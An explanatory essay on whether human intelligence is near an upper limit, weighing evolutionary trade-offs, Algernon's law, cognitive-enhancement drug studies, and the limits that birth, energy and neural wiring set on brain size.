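# Is Human Intelligence Near an Upper Limit?

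## What the question asks

Biologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have all argued over whether human intelligence is close to an upper limit. Biologists are interested partly because the human brain grew fast by evolutionary standards and then stopped growing. Technology forecasters care because a limit just above the human level would leave little room for any mind, biological or artificial, to be much more intelligent than ours. Hardly anyone in the debate thinks that intelligence can rise for ever, but people disagree about where the limit lies and what sets it. Even AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit*, an introductory page on advanced AI, accepts that a system far beyond us would not be infinitely intelligent. The title of a Philosophy Now article, *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, sums up the view that humans are already at the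 limit.

### Two claims that come apart

People who say that human intelligence is near an upper limit may mean that evolution could not make the human mind much better than it is. Or they may mean that no mind of any kind could be much more intelligent than a human one. Either claim can be true without the other, though people easily confuse them.

Human brains could be as good as evolution can make them and still be far from the limit of what is possible. If natural selection had made them as good at multiplication as an animal's brain could ever become, a pocket calculator would still be far better at it.

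In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, and a bright child can learn to play without error, so no mind, however intelligent, could do better against a careful opponent. Humans can therefore reach the upper limit of performance in this game. We can't infer from this whether human intelligence could still evolve further, because the limit would be the same even if another million years of selection could greatly improve the human brain.

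### Three kinds of ceiling

The two examples differ because a different thing sets the limit in each. The *evolutionary ceiling* is the level beyond which more intelligence would leave an organism with fewer offspring. The *physical ceiling* is the most that a brain built of neurons, the cells that carry and process signals, could do, whatever natural selection favoured. The *task ceiling* is the best result any mind could get on a given task. Perfect play sets it in noughts and crosses, chance in a fair lottery, and missing information in a detective's case where the evidence has burned.

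The evolutionary ceiling cannot be higher than the physical one, but it may be much lower. For example, a brain that needs more food than a forager could find might work well on a modern diet. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman has calculated a size beyond which a larger brain would lose processing power. His calculation concerns the physical ceiling, and evolution may have stopped well short of it. Task ceilings apply to both brains and machines.

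An upper limit could be a *hard limit*, which nothing can pass, or it could reflect *diminishing returns*, where each further gain takes more resources than the last but remains possible. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) discusses a mathematical model of human brain evolution that includes both. In the model, a forager's skill determines how efficiently she draws energy from her surroundings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her efficiency can never exceed 1, which is a hard limit. Below that limit, each added bit of skill raises efficiency by less than the last, and the modellers can make the curve flatten early or late. If it flattens early, a forager might stop learning at a point where a better-fed one would continue, and an observer could easily mistake that point for a hard limit.

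### Natural selection, trade-offs and local optima

Members of a species differ from one another, and their young inherit some of the differences. Through natural selection, variants that leave more surviving young than others become common over many generations. Biologists call this reproductive success fitness. Intelligence therefore spreads through natural selection only when it raises the number of descendants.

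Greater intelligence also involves *trade-offs*, in which improving one trait worsens another. The human brain is a standard example. *The Meaning of Brain Size* (Schoenemann, 2010) notes that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, that larger brains take longer to mature, and that a large-headed baby needs a wide birth canal while efficient walking on two legs needs narrow hips. Many genes also affect several traits at once, so selection for one trait will probably destabilise others, as *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) points out, and an animal's survival depends on all its traits together.

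Selection also works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. A walker in thick fog who only ever steps uphill will reach the top of some hill and stay there, though there may be a far higher one across the valley. Selection can get stuck in the same way at what biologists call a *local optimum*, a design that no small change improves, though a very different design might be better. For example, selection can't turn a leg into a wheel, because no series of small, useful changes leads from one to the other.

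González-Forero and Gómez-Robles argue that development further limits evolution by allowing only certain combinations of traits. Evolution stops at the fittest of these, even if other combinations would be fitter. In their model, the large human brain is a by-product of selection on fertility, because development ties brain size to fertility. Schoenemann had argued that brain tissue is such a burden on the body that its growth must have been an adaptation. The model does not refute him, since it relies on strong simplifications (females reproduce by cloning and have the same chance of survival at every age), but it does show that a large brain is not by itself proof that selection favored intelligence.

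### The human brain in figures

Hominins are the species on our side of the split from the chimpanzees. The average braincase of *Australopithecus afarensis*, a hominin that lived between about 3.9 and 3 million years ago, held 446 millilitres, according to figures that Tattersall and colleagues compiled. The average for people alive today is 1,330 millilitres, a threefold increase. The earliest known hominins had braincases of around 360 millilitres, so the increase since then is closer to fourfold. Brains have shrunk by about a tenth since the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, when members of our own species averaged 1,499 millilitres.

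Researchers disagree about how steadily hominin brains grew. Tattersall and colleagues call the growth episodic and irregular. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 fossil hominins and concluded that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in the later ones. If brain size had been slowly approaching a ceiling, its growth should have slowed rather than sped up. The later shrinkage, however, is hard to reconcile with the idea that bigger brains were always better.

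An adult human brain now weighs about 1,400 grams, about 2 per cent of body weight, and uses 19 to 24 per cent of the body's energy at rest, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024). A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 390 grams and uses 9 to 13 per cent. *From fossils to mind* puts the share above 60 per cent in children at the age when connections between neurons form fastest.

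The usual current estimate for the number of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. It replaced a figure of 100 billion that had circulated for years with no clear study behind it. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) showed that the newer estimate comes from the brains of only four men, and calculated that with so few brains the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later count of five women's brains by the same method gave 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Roberto Lent, whose group counted the women's brains, defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) but advised using it with caution. About 86 billion seems a fair estimate, with a wide margin of error.

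### Why "just above" needs a scale

The claim that human intelligence is near an upper limit is a claim about distance, so it needs a suitable unit, and IQ points are not one. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread in a population, at 15 points. A score of 130 therefore means that someone is two standard deviations above the average, ahead of about 98 people in 100, not that they have 30 per cent more intelligence. The scale also does not extend far upwards. On the usual bell curve, fewer than one person in 70 billion would have an IQ of 200, and only about eight billion people are alive to compare.

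Neurons can at least serve as a real unit, but the comparison depends on which ones are counted. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but that 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that plays a large part in controlling movement. Many researchers prefer to count neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is heavily involved in perception and thought. For the cortex, Pittella gives 16 billion neurons in humans, based on a study of four men, or about 10 billion, based on a later study of 43 people. He gives 7.4 billion for the only chimpanzee whose cortical neurons have been counted. Humans therefore have between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. If so small a factor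 accompanies the difference between fishing for termites and spaceflight, then a limit at twice the human count might still allow for abilities far beyond ours.

Dividing an animal's brain size by the size expected for its body produces yet another ranking. By that measure, the cotton-top tamarin, a monkey whose brain weighs about 10 grams, ranks slightly ahead of the chimpanzee. Schoenemann takes this result as a reason to distrust the measure.

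Humans rank much lower when judged by speed. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate that working memory, which holds what we are thinking about, handles 10 to 50 bits of information per second. They argue that human intelligence is high compared with that of other animals but may be low on a scale from zero to what physics allows. That is plausible for raw computing, but whether it holds for intelligence as a whole depends on how much of intelligence is raw computing.

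Performance on tasks is the most direct scale, though it can mislead when comparing species. Schoenemann gives the example of a visual puzzle with sweets as the reward, which would favor humans over dogs for reasons unrelated to how well they think. The size of a gap on a single task also depends on whether we compare accuracy or error rates. A doctor whose diagnoses are right 99% of the time can improve by at most one percentage point, but a doctor who is right 99.9% of the time makes only a tenth as many mistakes.

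### Is intelligence one quantity?

Perhaps no scale works because there is no single thing to measure. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium. He wrote that intelligence is a bundle of different abilities that varies by species, rather than a ladder with animals on the lower rungs, humans above them and machines about to climb past. By his account, a squirrel can remember the exact places of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, and nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He adds that, as engineers know, no design can be the best at everything, because improving one dimension makes another worse. On this view, the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

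The engineer's rule holds only among designs with the same budget. A lorry is worse than a racing bicycle at some things and better at others, but a new computer can beat a twenty-year-old one on every program that both can run. Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence should not be at our level or slightly above it, given that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to be finite. He acknowledges that this question requires him to set aside his own objection to treating intelligence as a single dimension. A finite limit could still be far above human intelligence, just as the speed of light is far above the speed of any runner.

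The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give a more careful version in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), where they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are vastly many possible goals and environments. Getting one number out of them would require sorting them into types, weighting each type, scoring a mind on all of them and combining the scores. One model built this way might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, equally reasonable model would give a very different figure. IQ tests don't solve this problem, they argue, because at best the scores correlate with broader abilities in one species. A language model with an above-average IQ score has shown only that it can do IQ tests. If they are right, neither human-level intelligence nor maximum intelligence is a well-defined point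 on a scale.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, the question of how far we are from *the* limit of intelligence has no answer. But we can still make some comparisons. If one mind does better than another on every task, it is ahead however we weight the tasks, so we don't need a single quantity to compare them. They accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which comes close to requiring it to do better on every task. They doubt that such a system is likely, and expect machines to keep combining superhuman strengths with odd failures. This is a prediction about what people will build, and evidence could prove it wrong.

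### The question, task by task

The remaining question has three parts, which need to be answered separately for each task. How large is the human range, meaning the gap between a weak or untrained human and the best human? Where is the task ceiling, and how far below it is the best human? What keeps people from reaching it: a brain that evolution never had reason to improve, the physics of neurons, or steeply diminishing returns that more resources could overcome? People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, while there is no limit to how many digits of pi could be recited. It is harder to tell how much room for improvement remains in the tasks people care about most, such as science, persuasion, strategy and invention, and the answer may differ between them.

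There are four competing positions. The first is that natural selection has already tuned the mind, so any easy improvement would have spread long ago. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) examines the reasoning behind this position, which an EA Forum entry presents as a question for anyone who proposes to enhance people: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not evolved that way already? The second position is that the obstacle is physical, and a brain made of neurons cannot be much better than ours. The third, the first-species argument, is that civilization began as soon as one species was barely able to start it, so there is no reason to expect that species to be near any limit. Bostrom has suggested that we may be about the stupidest species that could have started one. The fourth position is that the limit lies in the problems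 themselves, because chance and missing information make them hard for any mind, however good.

People who answer this question differently also disagree about whether the first versions of other inventions tell us anything about the first civilized mind, and about whether the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is a large or small part of the possible range of intelligence. They disagree about whether a limit on brains would also apply to machines. They also interpret the record differently on tasks where machines have already overtaken the best human players, and where we can check whether progress stalled soon afterwards or continued.

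## The case that natural selection has already tuned the mind

The argument that evolution has left no easy improvements to the human mind has four steps:

1. Intelligence helps people to survive and raise children, because it helps them to find food, plan a hunt or judge whom to trust.
2. Mutations, the random changes that create new genetic variants, often produce variants that raise intelligence a little. Over hundreds of thousands of years, most of the simple ones will have turned up many times.
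3. Natural selection spreads any variant that leaves its carriers with more surviving children.
4. If a simple change would make people more intelligent and most people still lack it, the change probably has a cost that outweighs its benefit, even if nobody has noticed the cost.

The argument therefore concerns gains in intelligence that a few mutations could produce without requiring much more food or a different body.

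For example, laboratory mice with extra activity in one type of receptor in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, remember better than ordinary mice. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, who published a detailed version of the argument in 2011, asked why such a small change does not seem to exist in any natural population if it is purely beneficial. One possible answer comes from the "Doogie" mice, a strain engineered to have better memory. They are also more sensitive to pain, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, and this would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild. One strain of mice can't establish a general rule, but this example fits the fourth step.

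### Algernon's law

The argument is best known as Algernon's Law, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky took from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, which becomes highly intelligent through surgery and then declines. In *Algernon's Law* (1996), Yudkowsky wrote that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". He was writing about brain surgery and drugs, before he became known for his warnings about AI.

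The rule covers only simple, major enhancements, so it does not exclude complicated redesigns or small gains. An evolutionary disadvantage also just means fewer descendants, which may not bother the person who has the enhancement. Yudkowsky based the rule on his impression that the brain had grown quickly and recently, but that all the major helpful mutations seemed to have occurred already. These two observations are in tension, because selection may not have finished improving a brain that was changing quickly until recently.

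Six months later, in a mailing-list post titled *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1997) described three ways in which greater intelligence could reduce the number of descendants. An angry mob might kill the genius, or the genius might lose interest in having children. The body might be unable to support the change, because a baby's head has to fit through the pelvis and neurons use a lot of energy. Or one mental ability might improve only by taking resources from another. This last possibility worried him most. He published the rule partly because he feared that some enthusiast would electrically stimulate his own frontal cortex, expecting to become superhuman.

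Yudkowsky also argued that such a transfer of resources would usually not be worthwhile. For example, an ability might work like a chess player who considers two possible moves at each turn. Looking ten moves ahead would then mean considering 1,024 lines of play (2 multiplied by itself ten times). If each line takes one neuron, doubling the number of neurons by taking them from a neighbouring ability would let the player look eleven moves ahead, only 10 per cent further.

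The calculation is right, but depth is only one measure of the benefit. If the eleventh move reveals a checkmate, it may be worth more than the other ten together. The example also shows diminishing returns, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it showed a hard limit. He compared his rule to Murphy's law, which engineers find useful without believing that everything always goes wrong. He listed possible ways around it, such as adding neurons, making them faster, extending the childhood period when the brain learns most easily, or removing boredom. He thought we would have to explain why evolution had not already made each of these changes.

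The essayist Gwern developed the idea in *The Algernon Argument* (2010) and applied it to nootropics, the drugs and supplements that people take to think better. If a pill is advertised as giving a large gain with no side effects, just by supplying more of a chemical that the brain already makes, we should ask why the body doesn't make more of it. This is a sensible reason to distrust such advertisements, but it doesn't apply to treatments that correct a deficiency. Iodised salt, for example, has raised intelligence in places where the diet lacked iodine.

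A change that is easy for a chemist may be hard for evolution, which weakens the inference from mutations to pills. A gene that affects a chemical in the brain may also affect it in the gut, whereas a drug might act only on the brain. Genes also interact. Suppose new versions of three genes would together improve memory, but any one of them alone makes it worse. Selection would remove each version whenever it arose by itself, so the better combination might never appear. The brain would be stuck at a local optimum, even though someone who could change all three genes at once might easily improve it.

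### When to stop paying attention

Hills and Hertwig made the argument more precise. They argued that increasing memory, focus or willpower involves trade-offs, both within a single task and between tasks. They found that users and some scholarly advocates of cognitive drugs assumed more of these abilities is always better, and they objected to that assumption.

Within a task, the difficulty is often knowing when to stop. An employer has to decide when to stop interviewing and hire someone, and a person solving a puzzle has to decide when to abandon an approach that isn't working. Giving up too early means missing most of the benefit, while carrying on too long takes time from something more useful.

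In their worked example, a person who spends *t* seconds on a goal earns a payoff of F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t), which rises quickly, then levels off toward 1. Switching to a new goal takes T = 5 seconds, during which the person earns nothing. If another similar goal is always available, the best strategy is to choose the *t* that maximizes the payoff per second, F(t)/(t + T).

| Seconds on each goal | Payoff per goal | Payoff per second, including the switch |
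|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.100 |
| 2.9 | 0.82 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 10 | just under 1 | 0.067 |
| 20 | just under 1 | 0.040 |

The rate is highest at about 2.9 seconds. At that point, the payoff from the current goal is growing at exactly the average rate for the whole cycle, so staying longer would lower the average. In symbols, F′(t) = F(t)/(t + T), where F′(t) is the rate at which the payoff is growing. A person who gives up after 1 second gets about 28 per cent less payoff per second than the maximum, and a person who stays for 10 seconds gets about 36 per cent less.

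A drug that lengthens concentration would therefore help someone who gives up after 1 second and harm someone who already switches at the best time. Hills and Hertwig expect that with many cognitive drugs, performance will likewise rise and then fall as the dose increases. The best time to spend on each goal also depends on the environment. If switching took 20 seconds instead of 5, that time would be about 4.6 seconds.

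This example explains why attention has a best setting, but it doesn't explain why people aren't more intelligent. Performance falls on the right-hand side because the person persists too long, not because the person thinks too well. Suppose a second person gathers the payoff twice as fast, so the 0.6 in the formula becomes 1.2. She does better than the first person for any length of time they both spend on each goal. Her best rate is about 0.130 per second, a quarter higher than the first person's. Nothing in the model prevents such a person from existing, so if evolution could not produce her, the reason must be a disadvantage that the model leaves out.

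### Why losses exceed gains

Hills and Hertwig look for that downside in the trade-offs between tasks. They assume that improving one ability eventually harms another, and that both abilities have diminishing returns. If so, improving either ability past the best balance does more harm than good.

Suppose that abilities A and B share ten units of brain tissue, and that performance on each is the square root of the number of units it has. With five units each, both score 2.24. Moving one unit from B to A raises A by 0.21 and lowers B by 0.24. Moving three units raises A by 0.59 and lowers B by 0.82, so the net loss grows as more tissue is moved.

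Hills and Hertwig argue that any trait in a stable evolutionary state must show this pattern. If moving tissue from B to A gained more than it lost, selection would already have moved it. This is correct, but only for traits in a stable state. We can't assume that human intelligence is in one, because that is part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

With the same numbers, moving one unit near the best balance lowers the total score by only about half of one per cent. If the total represents success in leaving descendants, a person who cares much more about A than about B would gladly accept that loss.

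### The evidence from drugs and unusual minds

The drug experiments that Hills and Hertwig cite generally fit their prediction. In a 2005 study by Randall, Shneerson and File, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues gave volunteers amphetamine in 2009 and tested them on puzzles that involve finding a word that links several others. People who had been doing badly improved, and those who had been doing well got worse.

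Later work suggests that the benefits for healthy people are small. In a 2020 meta-analysis of single-dose trials, Carl Roberts and colleagues found an average gain of about a tenth of a standard deviation for modafinil and a fifth for methylphenidate (Ritalin), but no reliable gain for amphetamine. An experiment by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) suggests that the drugs may also make the best performers worse, which these averages don't show. Volunteers took each of the three drugs and a placebo on separate occasions, and tried to choose the most valuable set of items that a rucksack could hold within a weight limit. On the drugs, they worked longer and made more moves but chose less valuable sets. Those whose effort was more productive than average on the placebo tended to be less productive than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Chance alone often brings high scorers closer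 to the average on a second test, but it wouldn't normally push them below it.

So existing drugs do not make capable people much more capable. But modafinil and the stimulants mainly affect wakefulness, motivation and attention, which we would expect to have an optimal level. We can't infer from their poor results what would happen if someone could give a developing brain more neurons.

Hills and Hertwig also discuss the Russian Shereshevskii, whose memory, according to the psychologist Alexander Luria, had "no distinct limits". He had trouble recognising faces because he noticed how they changed with each expression. Hills and Hertwig suggest that someone who remembers everything may be bad at separating what matters from what doesn't. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell from one man whether his memory caused the problem. Hills and Hertwig also mention a case that points the other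 way, Paul Erdős, who published close to 1,500 papers, perhaps more than any other mathematician, while taking 10 to 20 milligrams of Benzedrine or Ritalin a day with strong coffee.

Savants, people with one spectacular skill and poor abilities elsewhere, seem to be better evidence of a trade-off between tasks, but they can't show how often great skill in one area comes with weakness in another. The label picks out people with uneven abilities, so someone who is excellent at calculation and good at everything else would not count as a savant. Hills and Hertwig also cite experiments in which researchers produced savant-like skills in healthy volunteers by using magnetic pulses to suppress parts of the brain.

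Ordinary differences in working memory are more informative, but the evidence from them is mixed. People with a large working memory often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore, and they recall fewer items from a list after a change of context. But they tend to do better on many other mental tasks, including the SAT, the American college admissions test. If improving one ability usually damaged the others, we would expect people who score high on one test to do badly on other tests.

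Hills and Hertwig also cite a hypothesis that links inherited diseases among Ashkenazi Jews to selection for intelligence. The hypothesis is contested, and chance in a small founding population may explain the diseases instead.

### Does this rule out a "supermind"?

Hills and Hertwig write that the existence of evolved trade-offs "does not mean that the human mind is optimally designed", and they accept that it can be improved. However, they consider a "supermind", with enhanced abilities in every domain, possible but "extremely unlikely" according to evolutionary theory.

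The first conclusion follows from their argument, but the second needs an extra assumption. Trade-offs prevent everything from improving at once only if the resources and the basic design stay the same. In the example with ten units of tissue, A can improve only if B gets worse. With twelve units, each ability could have six and both would improve. Wiring the same ten units better might also improve both.

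The mind of the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had also evolved under trade-offs, and many mutations that helped one ability would have harmed another. Its human descendants still evolved generally superior minds, although a biologist applying this reasoning to the ape could have called that extremely unlikely. The biologist would have been right to expect drawbacks, because humans' brains made births difficult and increased their need for food. But these drawbacks did not reduce intelligence itself, so they didn't prevent a general improvement.

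A defender could reply that this took millions of years, and that Hills and Hertwig were writing about drugs. Their pessimism about drugs is reasonable, because a pill that changes the level of one or two brain chemicals will often just shift the balance between abilities, and is unlikely to supply the extra tissue or better wiring that would improve them all. But "extremely unlikely" goes well beyond their evidence as a claim about every mind that might evolve or be designed.

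### Three ways to do better than evolution

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned the same argument into a test for proposed improvements, which they called the evolutionary optimality challenge: why have we not already evolved them? They compare evolution to a very great engineer and ask how engineers with much less talent could still improve on its work. They allow three kinds of answer.

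The best trade-off may have changed because we no longer live as our ancestors did. A hunter-gatherer who concentrated on one thing for hours could have missed an approaching predator, whereas an office worker who looks up at every movement gets little done. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that drugs which narrow attention may help now even if they would have been harmful then. There has also been little specific selection for reading or formal mathematics, and they suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve both, perhaps while weakening our sense of smell or ability to find our way.

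This answer doesn't justify every stimulant. People with plenty of food have less need to save energy by sleeping, but Bostrom and Sandberg point out that sleep has other functions, which scientists understand poorly. A drug that lets us sleep less might therefore do more harm than one that makes us burn more calories.

Another answer is that our goals differ from what evolution favours. Yudkowsky imagined people who became exceptionally good at one kind of thinking by sacrificing other abilities. Such specialists would have done badly in the ancestral environment, where a skill like chess would not have protected them from predators. Today they might solve problems that nobody else could, and we might value that even if they had fewer children.

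Bostrom and colleagues add a condition, using the example of a pill that improves long-term memory. If better memory would have left our ancestors with fewer descendants, we should try to work out why. We may decide that the drawback is acceptable. If we have no idea what it is, we should be careful, because it could be a disease that appears only years later.

The remaining answer is that evolution could not have produced the improvement, or has not had time to. For example, evolution probably could not have put silicon chips in our heads, however useful they might have been for calculation. It can also get stuck at a local optimum that an engineer could escape by planning several changes together.

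Even a single beneficial mutation can take a long time to spread. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent, which would need 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, most of the time that our species has existed. (They describe the mutation as recessive, so it would help only people who inherit it from both parents. Such a mutation would take far longer, because at first almost nobody would have two copies.) Selection is also slow to remove the slightly harmful variants that make up the mutation load. The third step of the argument is therefore much more convincing for large benefits than for small ones.

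In the 2021 version of the challenge, written with Matthew van der Merwe, Bostrom and Sandberg keep the three answers but change some of the names, calling them altered tradeoffs, value discordance and evolutionary incapacity. They also ask why we have not evolved a *beneficial* enhancement, rather than just an enhancement. The added word matters because the definition of enhancement covers any improvement in how a part of the body functions. Sweating more than a healthy person normally does in the heat would count, though few people would want it.

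The same version answers a criticism by Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, who thought the challenge relied on the false belief that evolution is optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the challenge is meant to find where evolution is not optimal. They say that overestimating evolution would, at worst, make us too suspicious of some good enhancements. This is a good reply when the purpose is to avoid harming people, but it doesn't help show that human intelligence is near an upper limit, because overestimating evolution would then lead us to place the evolutionary ceiling too low.

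The argument gives good reason to doubt that a simple change to the brain, such as a single common mutation or a drug with the same effect, would have made our ancestors much more intelligent without leaving them fewer descendants. It gives much less reason to doubt improvements that need more food, safer births, several genetic changes at once, or materials that no animal can grow.

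## The case that a brain of neurons is near its physical limit

Natural selection may have stopped increasing human intelligence because little further increase was possible. A much larger brain might not fit through the mother's pelvis, might need more food than people could find, or might fill up with its own wiring. Birth, food and the length of childhood help set the evolutionary limit, which surgery or a reliable food supply could raise. Wiring and electrical noise set the physical limit, which doesn't depend on how people live.

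### Birth

In 1960, the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named the conflict between narrow hips and large-headed babies the obstetrical dilemma. He thought humans had solved it by evolving to give birth early, while the baby's head was still small.

Grunstra, Betti, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, defend the dilemma but not the idea that humans are born early. They point out that human pregnancy is about as long as expected for a primate of our size. Human newborns stand out because their brains have more growing left to do. At birth, the human brain has at most 30 per cent of its adult mass, compared with 40 to 65 per cent in the great apes.

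A human newborn's head is a tight fit for the mother's pelvis, but this is true of other primates too. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, measured the pelvises of 130 adult females from 29 primate species and the heads of 40 newborns. Humans have the tightest fit of any living ape. But the newborn's head is 1.92 times the size of the pelvic opening in squirrel monkeys, and 1.87 times in the cotton-top tamarin. These babies fit through partly because they are born face first, which presents a smaller area. In squirrel monkeys, the mother's ligaments also loosen and her hip bones separate during labour, which doubles the size of the opening.

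So evolution can make it possible to give birth to a baby whose head looks too big for the pelvis, but a roomier human pelvis would have drawbacks. *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (2025) used X-ray scans of 31,115 people and linked larger birth canals to slower walking and more hip arthritis, but also to less back pain. Anthropologists long assumed that a wide pelvis makes walking take more energy. Anna Warrener and colleagues found no such effect in women, according to *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties*. Researchers at the University of Vienna suggested in 2026 that even if total energy use hardly changes with a wider pelvis, the muscles at the side of the hip would work harder at each step and tire sooner on a long walk.

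*Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues, 2016) offers a mathematical explanation for why so many human births still go wrong after such a long period of selection. A bigger newborn usually has a better chance of surviving, and a narrow pelvis has advantages for the mother, so fitness rises slowly as the baby's head fits more tightly. Once the head no longer fits, fitness drops almost to nothing, because without surgery both mother and baby may die. Selection therefore keeps the average close to that point, and because people vary, some births always go past it.

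A caesarean removes the limit that the mother's pelvis sets on the size of a baby's head. More than one birth in five worldwide is now by caesarean, and nearly one in three in the United States, according to *‘Everyone in my family has C-sections’* (2025). Mitteroecker's group predicted from their model that decades of routine caesareans had already raised the rate of babies too large for the pelvis by 10 to 20 per cent, or about half a percentage point, as Cincinnati Children's *Risk of Caesarean Section is Heritable* reports. The obstetrician Grossman, in *Are human heads getting larger?*, objected that the group cited no evidence that newborns' heads had grown.

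There is now some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. KLI's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from the Konrad Lorenz Institute in Austria, describes a comparison by Watson and colleagues of Swiss birth records from 1896 to 1939 with French ones from 2011 to 2013. They found that the share of births at risk of a misfit was 0.05 per cent in the Swiss records and 14.6 per cent in the French ones, and they take this as support for the cliff-edge model. But the rise is nearly thirty times what the model had predicted, and four generations is very little time for selection. Better-fed mothers with bigger babies, or differences between the two populations, probably explain most of it.

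The constraint is unchanged for women who cannot reach a surgeon. Obstructed labour causes about one in seven maternal deaths in Ethiopia, according to *Reconsidering the developmental origins of adult disease paradigm* (2024).

Even a strict limit on size at birth would apply only to the newborn's head. *Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023) puts a newborn's brain at 28 per cent of the size of its mother's, or about 380 cubic centimetres if hers is 1,350. Adult brains could double in size without newborns' brains getting any larger if babies were born with 14 per cent of their adult brain size and grew the rest afterwards, which would shift the burden from birth to childhood. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, also thinks the pelvis is unlikely to limit the growth of the human brain.

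### Food and childhood

In 2012, Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that the mother's energy supply, rather than her pelvis, determines when labour starts. In their account, the fetus needs more energy every week, and labour starts when it needs more than the mother can provide. They put her maximum energy use at about 2.1 times what her body would use at complete rest if she were not pregnant.

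That figure came from a study of 12 British women. Cordey and colleagues combined 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries and found little sign of a ceiling. In four of the studies, the average had passed 2.1 by week 36. Energy use also varied a lot between groups of women, but the length of pregnancy hardly did. They calculated that a fetus would have to weigh about 4.9 kilograms to push its mother past 2.1 at 40 weeks. The average newborn in these studies weighed 3.35 kilograms.

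The energy view still has supporters. *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy* (2026) lists the mother's metabolism alongside her pelvis as a constraint on birth. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (2025) gives the example of twins, triplets and quadruplets, who are born earlier and weigh less the more of them there are. A crowded womb might also explain this. If the mother's energy use has a ceiling, modern life has probably moved most women further from it. In the studies Cordey and colleagues collected, women in richer countries generally used less energy relative to their resting rate, particularly before pregnancy, probably because they did less physical work.

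A fully grown brain uses little energy. Hofman puts its power at about 15 watts, or roughly 310 kilocalories a day, the energy in three bananas. A brain twice the size, using the same power per gram, would need another 310 kilocalories a day, about half the extra energy that the 12 British women needed in late pregnancy. That increase could determine whether a forager in a bad season has another child, but it hardly matters to someone who lives near a supermarket. Removing the heat and supplying the blood should not be a problem either. Hofman cites a 1995 analysis by the engineer Peter Cochrane and colleagues, who concluded that these factors alone would not limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size.

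A child's brain is much harder to feed than an adult's. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain's demand peaks at around age five, when it takes about 43 per cent of the energy a child uses in a day. They also found that children's bodies grow most slowly when the brain needs the most energy, which suggests that the brain's demand slows the body's growth. If the brain were twice as large, a five-year-old would need 43 per cent more food or would have to grow even more slowly. Many children now could get the extra food, but few in the Pleistocene could have relied on it.

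Slower growth delays reproduction, which Hofman treats as a drawback of a large brain. He notes that the human life span seems to have doubled over the 2.5 million years in which the brain more than tripled in size. The delay does more harm when childhood is more dangerous. If 2 per cent of children die each year, adding five years to childhood means losing nearly 10 per cent of those who would have grown up. At 0.1 per cent a year, which is more than the risk for school-age children in a rich country, the loss is half of one per cent. Medicine has removed most of the danger of a long childhood, but people who have children later still have fewer generations of descendants in a given time.

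Our ice-age ancestors had brains about a tenth larger than ours, even though they lacked modern surgery and food supplies. Their bodies were also somewhat larger, but the comparison still makes it unlikely that the body sets a hard limit at today's brain size.

### Why the wiring outgrows the cells

Grey matter contains the bodies of neurons and the short connections between neighbours. White matter consists mainly of axons, the long fibres that carry signals from one region to another. Many have a coat of myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals.

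If every region of the brain connected directly to every other region, doubling the number of regions would more than quadruple the number of connections. Four regions would need 12 one-way connections (4 × 3), and eight would need 56 (8 × 7). Brains avoid this by connecting neighbouring regions densely and distant ones sparsely. Hofman estimates that each module in the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, and that a signal can usually get from one module to any other in about two steps.

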